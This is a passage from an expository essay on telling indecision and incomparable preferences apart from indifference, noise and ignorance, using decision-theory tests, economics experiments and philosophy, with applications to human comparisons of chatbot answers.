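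The test can also miss indecision in people who act on permissible orderings. Suppose a person draws a new w for each choice, and consider the compromise C = (5.9, 5.9). C beats each of A and B 37.5 per cent of the time, but, as under Levi's rule, the person never picks C when A and B are both available. This breaks the second of Ok and Tserenjigmid's conditions. They prove that random choices among several utility functions fit an incomplete preference only if, whenever each function ranks some option on a menu above a given one, a single option on that menu beats it under every function. Here B beats C at w = 0.4 and A beats it at w = 0.6, but neither beats it at both.

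Ok and Tserenjigmid consider another reason for random choice, which they call experimentation: a person has a complete ranking and usually picks the best option, but sometimes tries a worse one. The even splits in their three-option example rule this out. The frequencies from varying weights do not, because a person who ranks A+ first, with A and B tied below it, could be trying B occasionally. So the percentages that the indecision test ignores can help rule out a rival explanation.

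### Noise that passes for indecision

In an additive random-utility model, each option has a fixed value plus a random amount that is redrawn for each choice, and the person picks the option with the highest total. Economists normally read this as one complete ranking plus noise, but Ok and Tserenjigmid prove that every such model can also be read as maximising an incomplete preference. Their version of the model assumes that the random amounts come from a finite list, that the list is the same for every option, and that every combination of amounts across options can occur.

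Under this reading, a person strictly prefers x to y when v(x) − v(y) is larger than the difference between the biggest and smallest random amounts. Suppose those amounts are +0.1 and −0.1, so the threshold is 0.2, and

$$v(A) = 6, \qquad v(B) = 6.125, \qquad v(A^+) = 6.25$$

A+ always beats A because its lowest total is 6.15 and A's highest is 6.1. B is within 0.2 of both, so it sometimes beats and sometimes loses to each. One ranking with noise therefore produces the same small-improvement pattern as the example with x, y and z. If both random amounts are equally likely, B beats A and A+ beats B 75 per cent of the time each. Both figures approach 50 per cent if B's two amounts stay equally likely while the probabilities that A gets +0.1 and that A+ gets −0.1 approach 1.

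A good fit by such a model is therefore not evidence that the choices reflect noise rather than indecision. But improving the other option as well can rule out this whole family of models. Let B+ = (4, 8.5). If B+ always beats B, its value in these models must be above 6.325. That is more than 0.2 above A's value, so B+ would always beat A too. In the running example, B+ does not always beat A, because A scores higher at w = 0.6.

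The same conflict arises for any values and any threshold. If A+ always beats A but doesn't always beat B, then v(B) must be greater than v(A), so if B+ always beats B, it must also always beat A. A developer who finds that A+ always beats A but not B, and that B+ always beats B but not A, can therefore reject every additive model of the kind in Ok and Tserenjigmid's proof.

This argument does not apply when similar options share noise. The proof requires that every combination of random amounts can occur, but some combinations never do if A and A+ always receive nearly the same amount. The argument also does not apply to the usual logit models, because their random amounts have no upper or lower limit, so no option is ever certain to be chosen.

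### Sequences of trades

Mandler (2009), in *Indifference and incompleteness distinguished by rational trade*, argues that indifference and incompleteness cannot be told apart by behaviour in one-shot choices, and looks instead at sequences of trades. Swapping two options can lead to a worse outcome than the one a person started with if they are indecisive between the options, but never if they are indifferent.

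Suppose the person owns A+. They don't prefer it to B, so they agree to swap. They don't prefer B to A either, so they swap again and end up with A, which is worse than A+. If A and B were equally good to them, they would have refused to give up A+ for B. This restates Eliaz and Ok's definition, because the swaps do harm only when some third option compares differently with A and B. That harm is a practical reason to distinguish indecision from indifference.

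When applied to real people, the criterion has the same problem with noise as the earlier ones. A person whose weight varies from choice to choice accepts B in exchange for A+ 35.3 per cent of the time and then A in exchange for B half the time, so the sequence leaves them worse off 17.6 per cent of the time. The Bradley-Terry model with a slope of 2.42 predicts the same figure, because it gives the same percentages for both swaps. A person who flips a fair coin at each swap ends up worse off 25 per cent of the time.

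Someone who never makes the harmful sequence might still be indecisive. In *Randomization vs. Selection* (2010), Danan shows that picking at random between options one can't compare may lead to a series of choices that loses money, but deliberately selecting one avoids the loss. In the running example, a person who settles on w = 0.4 gives up A+ for B and then keeps B. One who settles on w = 0.6 keeps A+. Neither ends up with A, though each may regard the other's weight as permissible.

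### Declining to choose

Gerasimou (2016), in *Indecisiveness, Undesirability and Overload Revealed Through Rational Choice Deferral*, proposes a test for people who are free to take nothing. In his model, a person takes an option only if it is at least as good as everything else on the menu. For any two options:

- The person is indifferent if, whenever both are available, they would take one exactly when they would take the other.
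- The person is indecisive if they never take either one while the other is available.
- The person prefers one if they take it from some menu and reject the other.

Gerasimou begins with a story about the economist Thomas Schelling, who found two attractive encyclopedias in a bookshop and bought neither, although he would happily have bought either if it had been the only one there. Unlike Eliaz and Ok's indecisive chooser, someone like this never breaks the weak axiom of revealed preference. They reveal their indecision by buying nothing rather than through an odd pattern of purchases. Forced comparisons can't reveal indecision this way because they require people to choose an option.

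People also put off choosing when no option is good enough, or when a menu is too complicated to be worth the effort. Gerasimou models these causes separately, and a few menus are enough to tell the three apart in the running example. The table assumes that (11, 4) is good enough to choose.

| Menu | Indecisive | Nothing good enough | Too complicated |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | takes A | takes nothing | takes A |
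| B alone | takes B | takes nothing | takes B |
| A and B | takes nothing | takes nothing | takes nothing |
| A, B and (11, 4) | takes (11, 4) | takes (11, 4) | takes nothing |

Adding (11, 4) helps the indecisive person choose, because it is better than both A and B. Adding A+ instead would not help, since A+ is still on a par with B. Someone who finds two options too complicated to compare should find three no easier, so adding (11, 4) doesn't help them. Gerasimou acknowledges that this prediction can fail in practice, because a clearly superior option may stand out.

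A developer could apply this to comparisons of chatbot responses. An annotator who declines to choose between two responses but approves each one when it appears alone is more likely to be undecided than one who rejects both.

### Waiting, selecting both and tossing a coin

An indifferent person might also decline to choose. Danan (2005), in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness*, therefore attaches a small gain to choosing immediately. An indifferent person has no reason to give up this gain. Danan assumes that a person is indecisive exactly when they strictly prefer to postpone the choice, so someone who waits despite the gain counts as indecisive.

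But ignorance also gives people a reason to wait. Suppose a person thinks that every weight from 0.4 to 0.6 is equally likely to be right, and will learn which one is before choosing if they wait. Choosing now is worth 6 on average and waiting is worth 6.2, so they should wait unless choosing now brings an extra gain of more than 0.2. A person who knows that all those weights are permissible has no single right weight to learn. They might still wait because they expect to settle on a preference or dislike committing before they have one.

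A person can also report that either option will do. *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences* (Gerasimou, 2021) lets people select any number of options from each menu and later draws one menu for payment. People who selected every option on that menu receive one at random. If they selected only some, they choose from the menu again and lose part of a cash payment if they take an option they had left out.

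With two options, the rules discourage someone who prefers A from selecting both, because that person might receive B. An indifferent person loses nothing by selecting both. Larger menus leave more room for careless answers, because someone who prefers A can select A and B, leave out C, and still take A at the end with the full payment.

Someone who selects both A and B may be indifferent or indecisive. To tell which, one can offer them B and A+, a slightly improved A. An indifferent person selects only A+, while an indecisive person may select both again. Gerasimou fits such answers with a complete ranking that allows ties, and measures inconsistency as the smallest number of answers that must be removed for the rest to fit. If someone selects both options from A and B and from A+ and B, but only A+ from A+ and A, one answer must be removed. That answer is usually interpreted as a mistake,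 but under parity none of the three answers is a mistake.

Paying for a coin toss is another sign of indecision. Mc Kiernan (2012), in *Indifference, indecision, and coin-flipping*, defines indecision as a positive preference for letting the least predictable device choose, which for two options would be a fair coin. Ong and Qiu (2023), in *Paying for randomization and indecisiveness*, apply a similar idea to people deciding whether to accept an unfair split of €20, where wanting the money conflicts with wanting fair treatment. Standard models with complete preferences predict that nobody will pay to randomise, because a mixture of two options is never better than the better one.

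Ong and Qiu derive a different prediction from a cautious rule, which judges each option by the lowest value any of the person's utility functions gives it. In the running example, A and B are each worth 5.6 at their worst weight. A fair coin toss between them has an expected value of 6 at every weight, because their values always add up to 12. A cautious person should therefore pay up to 0.4 for the toss.

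The payment reflects the person's caution as much as their conflict. The better of A and B is worth at least 6 at every permissible weight, so someone who follows a single permissible ordering would pay nothing. Someone who thinks one weight is right but doesn't know which would pay the same 0.4 if they used the same rule.

### Predictions of the five explanations

The table applies these questions to the five explanations of an even split and lists each prediction with the extra assumption it needs. Unless otherwise noted, the parity column describes people who have no settled preference. The gain and the fee are both 0.1, in the same units as the options' values.

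| Question | Equality | Noise | Ignorance | Disagreement | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B, repeated | varies, if people pick afresh | varies, if each slip is new | varies, if the guess at w changes | each person constant, if nobody slips | varies, if people pick afresh; constant, if they adopt one ordering |
| A+ against B | always A+, if people notice the improvement | A+ 64.7%, if the slope is 2.42 | A+ 64.7%, if guesses are spread evenly | 64.7% of people always pick A+, if weights are spread evenly | A+ 50%, if by fair coin; 64.7%, if by a random permissible ordering |
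| A+ against A | always A+, if people notice the improvement | A+ 64.7%, if noise is independent; nearly always, if shared | always A+, if people know both dimensions count | always A+, if everyone values both dimensions | always A+, if people notice the improvement |
| One pick from A, A+ and B | always A+, if people notice the improvement | A+ 48%, A 26%, B 26%, if noise is independent | A+ or B, never A, if the guess changes | each person always A+ or always B, if weights are fixed | A+ or B, never A, if people pick afresh |
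| Select any number from A+ and B | A+ only, if people notice the improvement | one, if people trust their impression | one, if people act on a guess; both, if they are cautious | one, always the same, if weights are fixed | both, if people are content with either |
| Choose between A and B now for a gain, or wait | choose now, if waiting has no other appeal | choose now, if a later look is no clearer | wait, if people will learn w | choose now, if people are sure of their ranking | wait, if people dislike committing; choose now, if they don't |
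| Pay a fee to toss a coin between A and B | no, if the toss has no appeal of its own | no, if people trust their impression | yes, if people are cautious; no, if they average over w | no, if people are sure of their ranking | yes, if people are cautious; no, if they follow one ordering |

A developer can sort the five explanations into four groups with one question, the choice from A, A+ and B, by asking the same people repeatedly and recording who gave which answer. Under equality, everyone always picks A+. Under disagreement, each person gives the same answer every time, but some pick A+ and others pick B. Under independent noise, people pick A about a quarter of the time. Under ignorance or parity, each person switches between A+ and B and never picks A. If the developer offers only pairs, the same sorting takes two questions, A+ against B and A+ against A.

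Twenty repetitions per person would be plenty if the assumptions held. A person with independent noise would avoid A in all 20 picks about 0.2 per cent of the time. A person whose weight varied would give the same answer all 20 times less than 0.1 per cent of the time.

A developer can't count on finding such menus in data already collected, because two responses to a prompt rarely come with a slightly improved copy of one of them. The developer would have to write the copy and ask about it. *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?* (Cajueiro and Ribeiro, 2025) shows that when the analyst doesn't choose the menus, testing whether choices fit an incomplete preference becomes computationally hard and may even require an infinite dataset.

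As with pairs, noise produces the same choice pattern as ignorance and parity if similar options share the same noise. Parity produces the same pattern as disagreement if people adopt one permissible ordering and keep to it. Offering a gain for choosing now would distinguish ignorance from parity if people who face parity saw no point in waiting, but Danan's test assumes that indecisive people do want to wait.

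## Experiments with repeated, multiple and declined choices

Economists have tried several of these tests on people, using headphones, gift cards, lotteries and lines on a screen as the options. Participants often change their answer when a question is repeated, select more than one option or decline to choose. The number who are undecided is harder to estimate, because people also do these things when they are indifferent, make mistakes or like leaving a decision to chance.

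### Declining to choose a headset

In *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022), Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues offered people menus of two to five headsets with similar prices but different strengths, such as a well-known brand or a wireless connection. One group had to pick a headset from every menu, while the other could answer "I'm not choosing now". At the end, each person chose again from one randomly drawn menu, and one person in four won the headset they chose. In the first of two experiments, winners lost £1 of a cash payment if they had declined to choose from that menu earlier, and £4 if they switched from the headset they had picked. In the second, the charges were 50p and £6.

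About a third of the 154 people in the free group declined at least once. Gerasimou's model of incomplete preferences, in which an undecided person takes nothing, fitted 81 per cent of these people, and 29 per cent of the whole free group, better than a complete ranking did. Eight people declined on all or nearly all of the menus, and their fits mean little because a person who ranked no headset above any other would do the same.

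People also seemed to choose more consistently when they could decline, but most of the difference disappears after adjusting for chance. In the free group, 71 per cent never broke the weak axiom of revealed preference, compared with 57 per cent of the 128 people in the forced group. People who pick from fewer menus have fewer chances to contradict themselves, so Costa-Gomes and colleagues estimated how often random picks from the same menus would look perfectly consistent. Subtracting those estimates leaves 61 per cent for the free group and 57 per cent for the forced group.

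A personality questionnaire gives some further support. Among the third of people who described themselves as most indecisive, 47 per cent were consistent when forced to choose and 78 per cent when free to decline. Among the most decisive third, the figures were 70 and 72 per cent. Forcing a choice therefore mainly reduced the consistency of people who find choosing hard, though skipped menus again inflate the figures for those who were free to decline.

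Another explanation is that people may have declined because they didn't know enough about the options. In the first experiment, they could try out the headphones before their final choice, so declining gave them time to learn more. In the second, they learned nothing new but declined about as often. This is some evidence against ignorance as the explanation, but it is weaker because the charge for declining was half as large in the second experiment.

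The charges were also very small. Only one person in four won anything and only one menu counted, so declining to choose from a particular menu cost less than a penny on average. And someone whose tastes fluctuate had a good reason to decline. In the second experiment, declining was cheaper than picking for anyone who thought they had more than a one-in-twelve chance of later paying £6 to switch.

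Not everyone who declines does so because of a conflict. The first experiment included menus with a single headset, and 58 people in the free group declined at least one of these. Costa-Gomes and colleagues excluded them from the main analysis, leaving 86 people in that group, and report that including them makes the results stronger. The second experiment had no such menus, so it could not identify people who would decline a headset even when it was the only one offered.

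### Selecting several gift cards

In the headset experiments, people who were indifferent between headsets still had to pick one or none. In *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (Gerasimou, 2021), a study since revised and published in 2026, people could select as many options as they liked. The options were six bundles, each with two £10 gift cards for local shops, cafés and restaurants. Each person saw 50 menus of two, three or four bundles. One menu was drawn, and they received a bundle from it. They also received £2.40, minus £1.20 if they ended up taking a bundle they had left out of their selection. One group was free to decline to choose from a menu, which cost them 30p if that menu was drawn.

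Gerasimou excluded nine of the 282 participants because they always declined or always selected everything. On menus of two, the free group selected one bundle 75 per cent of the time, both 14 per cent and neither 12 per cent. So the same people used both answers, selecting both bundles and declining to choose, as one would expect if indifference and indecision are different states.

Gerasimou then looked for the preferences that best explained each person's 50 answers. The distance between a person and a model is roughly the number of answers that would have to change to fit the model. Selecting only one of two equally good bundles counts as half an error. The table counts people within five errors of a model. None of 10,000 simulated people who answered at random came within 13 errors of any model.

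| Best-fitting model | Forced group (138) | Free group (135) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete ranking, ties allowed | 61 | 30 |
| Incomplete ranking, select whatever no option beats | 16 | 7 |
| Incomplete ranking, decline unless one option is at least as good as all the others | 0 | 37 |
| None within five errors | 61 | 61 |

In Gerasimou's 2026 summary, around 55 per cent of people are well explained overall, 33 per cent by a complete ranking and 22 per cent by incomplete preferences. In the free group alone, incomplete preferences were the best fit for 44 people, or 33 per cent. Of the 37 who followed the declining model, 30 were also indifferent between some bundles. This is good evidence that indifference and incomplete preferences can be told apart in practice, at least when people can both select several options and decline.

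It is less clear that incomplete preferences were a stable feature of these people. Gerasimou split each person's answers into the first 25 and the last 25 and fitted the models to each half. In the free group, only 15 of the 74 people whose choices the models explained well had the same best model in both halves and overall. Another 17 went from incomplete preferences in the first half to a complete ranking in the second. Some of the switching probably comes from the smaller samples, since fitting a model to 25 answers is less reliable than fitting it to 50. But these 17 people may also have worked out what they wanted as they went along. *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis* (Dohmen and Gerasimou, 2025) investigates this by showing people the same 15 menus of lotteries repeatedly without feedback.

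The gift-card results count against the rival explanation that people declined because the menus were too complicated. The free group declined less often as menus grew, on 12 per cent of menus of two, 7 per cent of menus of three and 4 per cent of menus of four. Indecision could produce this pattern, because a larger menu is more likely to contain a bundle that beats the ones a person can't rank. The layout may also have contributed to it, because the option to decline was always at the bottom of the list and people often had to scroll down to reach it.

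Selecting several bundles also does not always indicate indifference. The forced group selected both bundles from 16 per cent of the pairs, and exactly two bundles from 47 per cent of the menus of three. If everyone had a complete ranking of the six bundles and always selected exactly the best ones, ties in 16 per cent of pairs could lead them to select exactly two bundles from at most 38 per cent of the menus of three. Some people may have selected two to keep the choice open, since the payment rules let them choose between the two later at no cost.

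### Asking the same question three times in a row

Someone whose taste drifts, or who misjudges an option, might answer a question differently an hour later, but has much less reason to do so ten seconds later. *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2015) uses this idea to separate deliberate variation from noise. In the experiment, 80 undergraduates in Los Angeles chose between pairs of lotteries, and one randomly drawn answer counted for payment. In one part, each question came up three times with other questions in between, and the participants didn't know about the repetition. In another part, they saw a question three times in a row and knew that they would.

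In one typical hard question, the first lottery paid 38 tokens on three faces of a four-sided die and 77 on the fourth. The second paid 16 tokens on two faces and 94 on the other two. Twenty tokens were worth a dollar. For each kind of question, the table shows the share of people who changed their answer at least once.

| Kind of question | Repetitions far apart | Repetitions in a row |
|---|---|---|
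| One lottery pays at least as much on every face | 6% | 0% |
| One lottery is clearly better, though not on every face | 3% | 6% |
| Neither lottery is clearly better | 90% | 70% |

These figures combine several questions. On any single hard question, between 33 and 51 per cent of people changed their answer. If everyone had tossed a fair coin each time, 75 per cent would have changed theirs. The lower observed rates suggest that many people had a settled preference about any given pair.

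When Agranov and Ortoleva asked new participants one hard question with prizes ten times as large, half of them still changed their answer. In similar tests, 34 per cent changed their answer about whether to take money now or later, and 42 per cent changed their answer about how to divide money between people.

Someone who faces parity and picks afresh each time would behave in this way, and so would someone who likes to hedge. Only one answer counted, so choosing the first lottery twice and the second once amounts to a two-thirds chance of playing the first. Among participants who changed their answers between identical questions in a row, almost all said so afterwards and 79 per cent said it was deliberate, usually mentioning hedging or diversification. Agranov and Ortoleva conclude that most of the variation was deliberate, but acknowledge that random changes in taste could explain it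 if tastes can change at every question, even between identical questions in a row.

Hedging is hard to separate from indecision as an explanation for changed answers because both may come from having several preference orderings. Agranov and Ortoleva explain hedging with a cautious rule like Ong and Qiu's, under which a person judges each lottery by the least favourable of their utility functions. Someone who follows this rule has several orderings but combines them into one complete ranking of lotteries and mixtures. A taste for randomising is therefore evidence against treating each change of answer as an arbitrary pick, but not against a set of orderings.

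### Inconsistency and strength of preference

Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, argue that ordinary noise explains most inconsistency, and that people contradict themselves more often when two options are closer in value. Agranov and Ortoleva had found little sign of this once they controlled for whether a question was hard. But the hard questions in their experiment all had very small differences in value and the easy ones had large differences, so controlling for difficulty also removed nearly all the variation in those differences.

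To separate the two, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues gave people 57 pairs of lotteries, using 20 to estimate each person's utility function and the other 37, most of which had intermediate differences, to test the prediction. People contradicted themselves more often when the estimated utilities were closer. They could also choose a random mixture directly, but the mixtures they chose did not match how often they picked each lottery in repeated questions. This is strong evidence that people don't usually vary their answers to carry out a planned mixture.

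It is weaker evidence against indecision, because a range of weights can make inconsistency fall as the average difference in value grows, which the noise account also predicts. In the running example, when w varies between 0.4 and 0.6, people choose B over A half the time, over A+ about 35 per cent of the time and over (10, 4) never. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues accept that incomplete preferences could explain their results if preferences are more incomplete close to indifference, and a range of weights has this property. Telling the accounts apart would require varying how similar the options are while keeping the difference in value fixed, as in the comparisons of A+ with A and with B.

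Their argument also concerns repetitions that are far apart, so it doesn't explain why so many people change their answer to a question they have just answered.

### Tossing a coin

A person who picks a lottery might be guessing, but asking for a coin toss is some evidence that the person favours neither option. Agranov and Ortoleva offered a toss for one token (five cents), and 29 per cent of people took it at least once. In a later experiment by Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, 56 of 221 people paid for a toss at least once, but people chose the paid toss only 4.5 per cent of the time when it was available. They chose a toss much more often when it was free.

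Another of their experiments casts doubt on whether indecision explains the free tosses. When they halved every prize in a pair of lotteries, people asked for a coin toss more often. In the running example, halving all the scores changes the difference between A and B from 8w − 4 to 4w − 2, which has the same sign at every weight. The same orderings disagree as before, so the extra tosses probably reflect the smaller stakes.

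People sometimes ask for a coin toss even when they know that one option is better. Duffy and Smith (2024), in *The random thickness of indifference*, showed 113 people pairs of lines and paid them more the longer the line they chose. Participants knew that one line in each pair was longer, and in half the trials they could leave the choice to a computerised coin toss. Only 21 people never did so. People asked for a toss 19 per cent of the time when the lines differed by one pixel out of 240, compared with 2 per cent when they differed by 30 pixels.

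Participants were also inconsistent about asking for a toss. In 518 cases, a person asked for one at least once in five trials with the same pair, but they asked every time in only three of those cases. Two lengths can't be on a par, so neither asking for a toss nor doing so inconsistently is enough to show parity.

Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl tried to separate indecision from a taste for randomising by charging people to randomise. According to Costa-Gomes and colleagues, participants in the 2019 study made a series of choices between a lottery with known odds and a bet on the same two prizes with unknown odds. They could also let a random device choose, and half did so more than once, which models with complete preferences cannot explain in this series. In a second experiment, about half of the repeated randomisers never paid even a small amount to use the device, while about a third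 always did. Cettolin and Riedl interpret the first group as undecided because their beliefs were uncertain, and the second as liking to randomise.

If the proportions carry over between the two experiments, about a quarter of all participants were undecided in this sense. Counting only people who refuse to pay to randomise sensibly excludes those who enjoy a gamble, but it may also exclude undecided people who are cautious. In Ong and Qiu's ultimatum game, responders were willing to pay to randomise between accepting and rejecting an offer, as the cautious rule predicts. Participants in the Cettolin and Riedl study were also uncertain about the odds, so their indecision is closer to ignorance than to parity.

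### Reporting that two options can't be ranked

Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, let people say directly that they could not rank two monetary gambles. Such an answer is hard to reward because nobody can check it. Nielsen and Rigotti therefore used each person's rankings to estimate their preferences, predicted their choices in questions the person had not seen, and paid them according to the predicted choices. This gave people a reason to describe their preferences accurately.

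About 40 per cent of participants reported that they could not rank at least one pair, but most of them did so rarely. Imprecise tastes seemed to cause this more than imprecise beliefs about the odds did, so these reports are more relevant to parity than the randomising in the Cettolin and Riedl study.

The same people violated transitivity far more often when they were forced to choose. Incompleteness and indifference could explain about a third of these violations. The rest must have other causes, presumably including mistakes. By indirect measures, as many as 98 per cent of participants showed some incompleteness, but this figure is much less convincing than the 40 per cent because it relies on interpreting inconsistent choices as indecision.

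### Moral choices

In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2021) asked people online which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and let some of them answer that they would flip a coin. The paper compares several models of why people give that answer. In some models, they do so because the patients' scores are too close, and in others because the reasons on each side conflict.

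In this setting, people may also choose the coin out of fairness rather than indecision, because it gives both patients the same chance. The small-improvement test would not rule out this explanation, because a person who thinks both patients deserve an equal chance may still want the coin after learning that one of them would live a few weeks longer with the kidney.

In *On the Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) instead asked participants the same questions about kidneys in ten sessions over two weeks. On average, participants changed their answers to controversial cases around 10 to 18 per cent of the time. They changed more often on questions that took them longer and that they found more difficult. They may have been picking afresh between permissible answers, or they may have been unsure which answer was right. The answers had no real consequences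 in either kidney study.

### Ties between AI answers

Some websites let users compare answers from two language models and either vote for one or declare a draw. To use the draws, a developer needs a model with three outcomes. A standard extension of the Bradley-Terry model, which the statistician Roger Davidson proposed in 1970, gives the chance of a tie as

$$P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu}{e^{d/2} + e^{-d/2} + \nu}$$

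where d is the difference between the two scores and ν controls how common ties are. A tie is most likely when the scores are equal.

This model fails the small-improvement test for the same reason as the original. With ν = 1 and the earlier slope of 2.42, it predicts that people will call A and B a tie 33 per cent of the time. It predicts ties 32 per cent of the time for both A+ and B and A+ and A, because A+ is ahead by the same amount in both pairs. But nobody who notices that A+ is an improved copy of A would call those two a tie. The votes could show this difference between the pairs, but fitting the model discards it.

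In practice, draws between AI answers seem to have little to do with parity. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, question the usual assumption that a draw means two language models are equally good. They found that rating systems predicted outcomes 1 to 3 per cent better, in relative terms, when draws did not change the ratings in three sets of votes. Draws were about 1.37 times as likely on very easy questions and 1.35 times as likely on highly objective ones. A more likely explanation than parity is that both models often get an easy question right. If most draws came from answers with different, competing merits, one would expect more of them on subjective questions.

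A draw button also combines reasons that a developer would want to keep apart. A user might press it because the answers are equally good, because each is better in a different way, or because checking them would take too long. Christiano and colleagues did separate "equally good" from "unable to compare". Offering users who declared a draw an improved copy of one answer would help separate the first two reasons.

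### What response times add

Many models of choice treat a decision as a gradual accumulation of evidence. At each moment the person receives a noisy signal about which option is better, and they choose once the running total reaches a threshold. When the options are close in value, the signals are weaker on average, so people choose more slowly and contradict themselves more often. *Time will tell* shows that response times can help recover which option a person prefers, even when the choices are noisy.

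The gift-card data mostly follow this pattern. People with less consistent choices also took longer on average, with correlations of 0.35 and 0.45 in the two groups. But declining did not always look like a slow, conflicted choice. On menus of two, people in the free group took 6.2 seconds to decline and 6.0 to select one bundle. On menus of four, they took 12.7 seconds to decline and 9.0 to select one. Gerasimou takes the increase with menu size as evidence that people considered the options before declining and weren't just trying to finish early. People who selected both bundles from a pair took 7.9 seconds, including the time for an extra click.

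In the line experiment, Duffy and Smith found that people were fastest when they chose the right line, slower when they chose the wrong one, and slowest when they asked for a coin toss. A slow request for a toss can therefore come from difficulty in seeing which line is right, even when no options are on a par. A slow answer shows that a comparison is hard, but the difficulty can come from equality, ignorance or parity.

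Response times would be more useful if researchers measured them for all three comparisons in the small-improvement test. At w = 0.5, the value of A+ is 0.25 higher than that of both A and B. If people choose quickly between A+ and A but slowly between A+ and B, the difference in value can't explain why one choice takes longer. People might still choose faster between A+ and A because similar options are easier to compare, as with the rectangles.

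### How much indecision is left

The estimated share of undecided people depends a good deal on which other explanations for their choices are excluded. Incomplete preferences were the best model for 29 per cent of the free group in the headset experiments and 33 per cent in the gift-card experiment, and the Cettolin and Riedl study suggests about a quarter. Indifference does not explain these figures well, except in the headset experiments, where people could not select two options. Temporary indecision and noise probably explain part of them. If we count only people whose best model stayed the same across both halves of the gift-card experiment, at most 15 of the 135 people in the free group, or 11 per cent, had stable incomplete preferences.

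These experiments suggest that between a tenth and a third of people are undecided about some everyday options, though usually only a minority of those options. The low end is probably too low, because it depends on classifying people from 25 answers. The estimate may not apply to careers or moral dilemmas, where conflicts are likely to be more common.

Few of these experiments include a slightly improved option, but some economists have come close to running the small-improvement test by using lists of choices. In a later study by Agranov and Ortoleva, which Duffy and Smith describe, people compared lotteries with sure payments over many rows and could randomise between the two. Costa-Gomes and colleagues explain that one option in such a list stays fixed while the other changes from row to row. Suppose the lottery is B and the sure payment rises from $10 (A) to $10.50 (A+). A+ is more money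 than A, so nobody needs to ask which is better. Someone who is indifferent between B and $10 should take the $10.50, so an expected-utility maximiser would randomise in at most one row. More than 70 per cent of people randomised in two or more.

Their behaviour rules out equality if randomising means the person prefers neither option. But someone with complete preferences who likes to hedge could also randomise over a range of payments, as Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge. Costa-Gomes and colleagues describe another kind of list, in which people say in each row whether they are sure they prefer the lottery, sure they prefer the money, or unsure. This avoids hedging, but people can exaggerate the range over which they are unsure without losing money.

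The line experiment provides a control for such lists. People asked for a coin toss 19 per cent of the time when the lines differed by one pixel, and 18 per cent when they differed by four. This small change barely affected their requests, even though one line was always better. The comparison isn't exact, because people can fail to notice a few pixels but not an extra 50 cents.

The design closest to a direct test is by Eric Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer (2006), again as Costa-Gomes and colleagues describe it. People could commit at once to a slightly improved lottery or a slightly improved cash payment, or keep the choice between the two original options open for a week. Danan and Ziegelmeyer counted someone as undecided if they preferred the open choice to both improved options, since a person who was indifferent or had a settled preference would take an improvement.

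Someone might also wait because they expect to learn the right weight during the week, which makes keeping A and B open worth 6.2 on average. They should still commit to A+, which is worth 6.25, but they should wait if offered a smaller improvement instead, such as (8.2, 4), which is worth only 6.1. *Small amendment arguments*, by van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), works out in general which assumptions about rational choice such tests need to reveal incomplete preferences.

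## Ignorance, parity and what behaviour can establish

Suppose a developer has ruled out slips and indifference and is confident that someone is undecided between A = (8, 4) and B = (4, 8). The person may be undecided only because they don't know which option is better. Even if they know everything about A and B, their indecision doesn't establish which preferences they could hold without making a mistake.

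### The view that one option is always better

Epistemicists believe that ignorance explains every apparent case of parity. In their view, either one option is better or the two are equally good, and people can't tell which. Wang, who disagrees, calls this a minority position among philosophers. In the running example, an epistemicist would say that only one weight w on the first dimension is correct and that anyone who uses another is mistaken, though perhaps blamelessly.

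One argument for epistemicism is that it needs fewer dividing lines. If every w from 0.4 to 0.6 is permissible, then as x rises from 4 to 12, the option (x, 4) is worse than B until x reaches about 6.7, on a par with B until x reaches 10, and better after that. Epistemicists object that nothing explains why parity begins and ends at those points. If the single correct weight is 0.5, the only dividing line is at x = 8. But epistemicists can't easily explain why the correct weight is exactly 0.5 either, so the advantage is small.

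Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, reach a similar conclusion from how people use words such as "better" and "funnier". They defend the principle that if it makes sense to ask how good each of two things is, one of them is at least as good as the other. Part of their evidence is that people readily infer "Kyle's paper is better" from "Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's". The inference sounds valid even to someone who knows nothing about either paper, but if the papers were on a par, the premise would be true and the conclusion false.

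Dorr and colleagues also point out that a good career seems obviously better than one that isn't good. The running example shows how parity can conflict with this. Suppose an option counts as good if it is worth at least 6 at every permissible weight. Then D = (6.1, 6.1) is good and A is not, because A is worth only 5.6 at w = 0.4. But D and A are on a par, since A is worth 6.4 at w = 0.6, which is more than D's 6.1. Choosing another definition of "good" may not help. Dorr and colleagues imagine a long series that alternates between two kinds of career and gradually improves from bad to good, with each career on a par with the next. Somewhere in the series, a career that isn't good is on a par with one that is, unless parity happens to fail exactly where the careers become good. The same problem arises for "very good" and "extremely good".

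Risberg and Carlsson (2024) reply to this second argument in *In defense of value incomparability* and defend the possibility that some things are incomparable in value. Dorr and colleagues say that there seem to be possible cases in which neither a preference nor indifference is required. They conclude that Rabinowicz is wrong to define "better" through required preferences. So even if they are right about the English word "better", a developer could still try to learn the set K of permissible orderings, but "parity" might be the wrong name for what it represents.

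### Vagueness and loose talk in the small-improvement test

Dorr and colleagues use vagueness to explain why the small-improvement test seems to show that A and B are neither equal nor ordered. People sometimes say that a man with thinning hair is not bald, but not not bald either. Taken literally, this is a contradiction, so they presumably mean that he is neither definitely bald nor definitely not bald. Similarly, someone who says that A+ = (8.5, 4) isn't better than B may mean only that it isn't definitely better. All the judgements in the test could then be correct in this weaker sense even if one option is better.

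This differs from epistemicism, because a borderline case of baldness need not involve a hidden fact about how many hairs a man must have to not be bald. Dorr and colleagues leave open which theory of vagueness is right. Whether "better" is vague or allows for parity matters less for preference learning than for philosophy, because people who hold either view can use the same range of weights and would expect the same choices.

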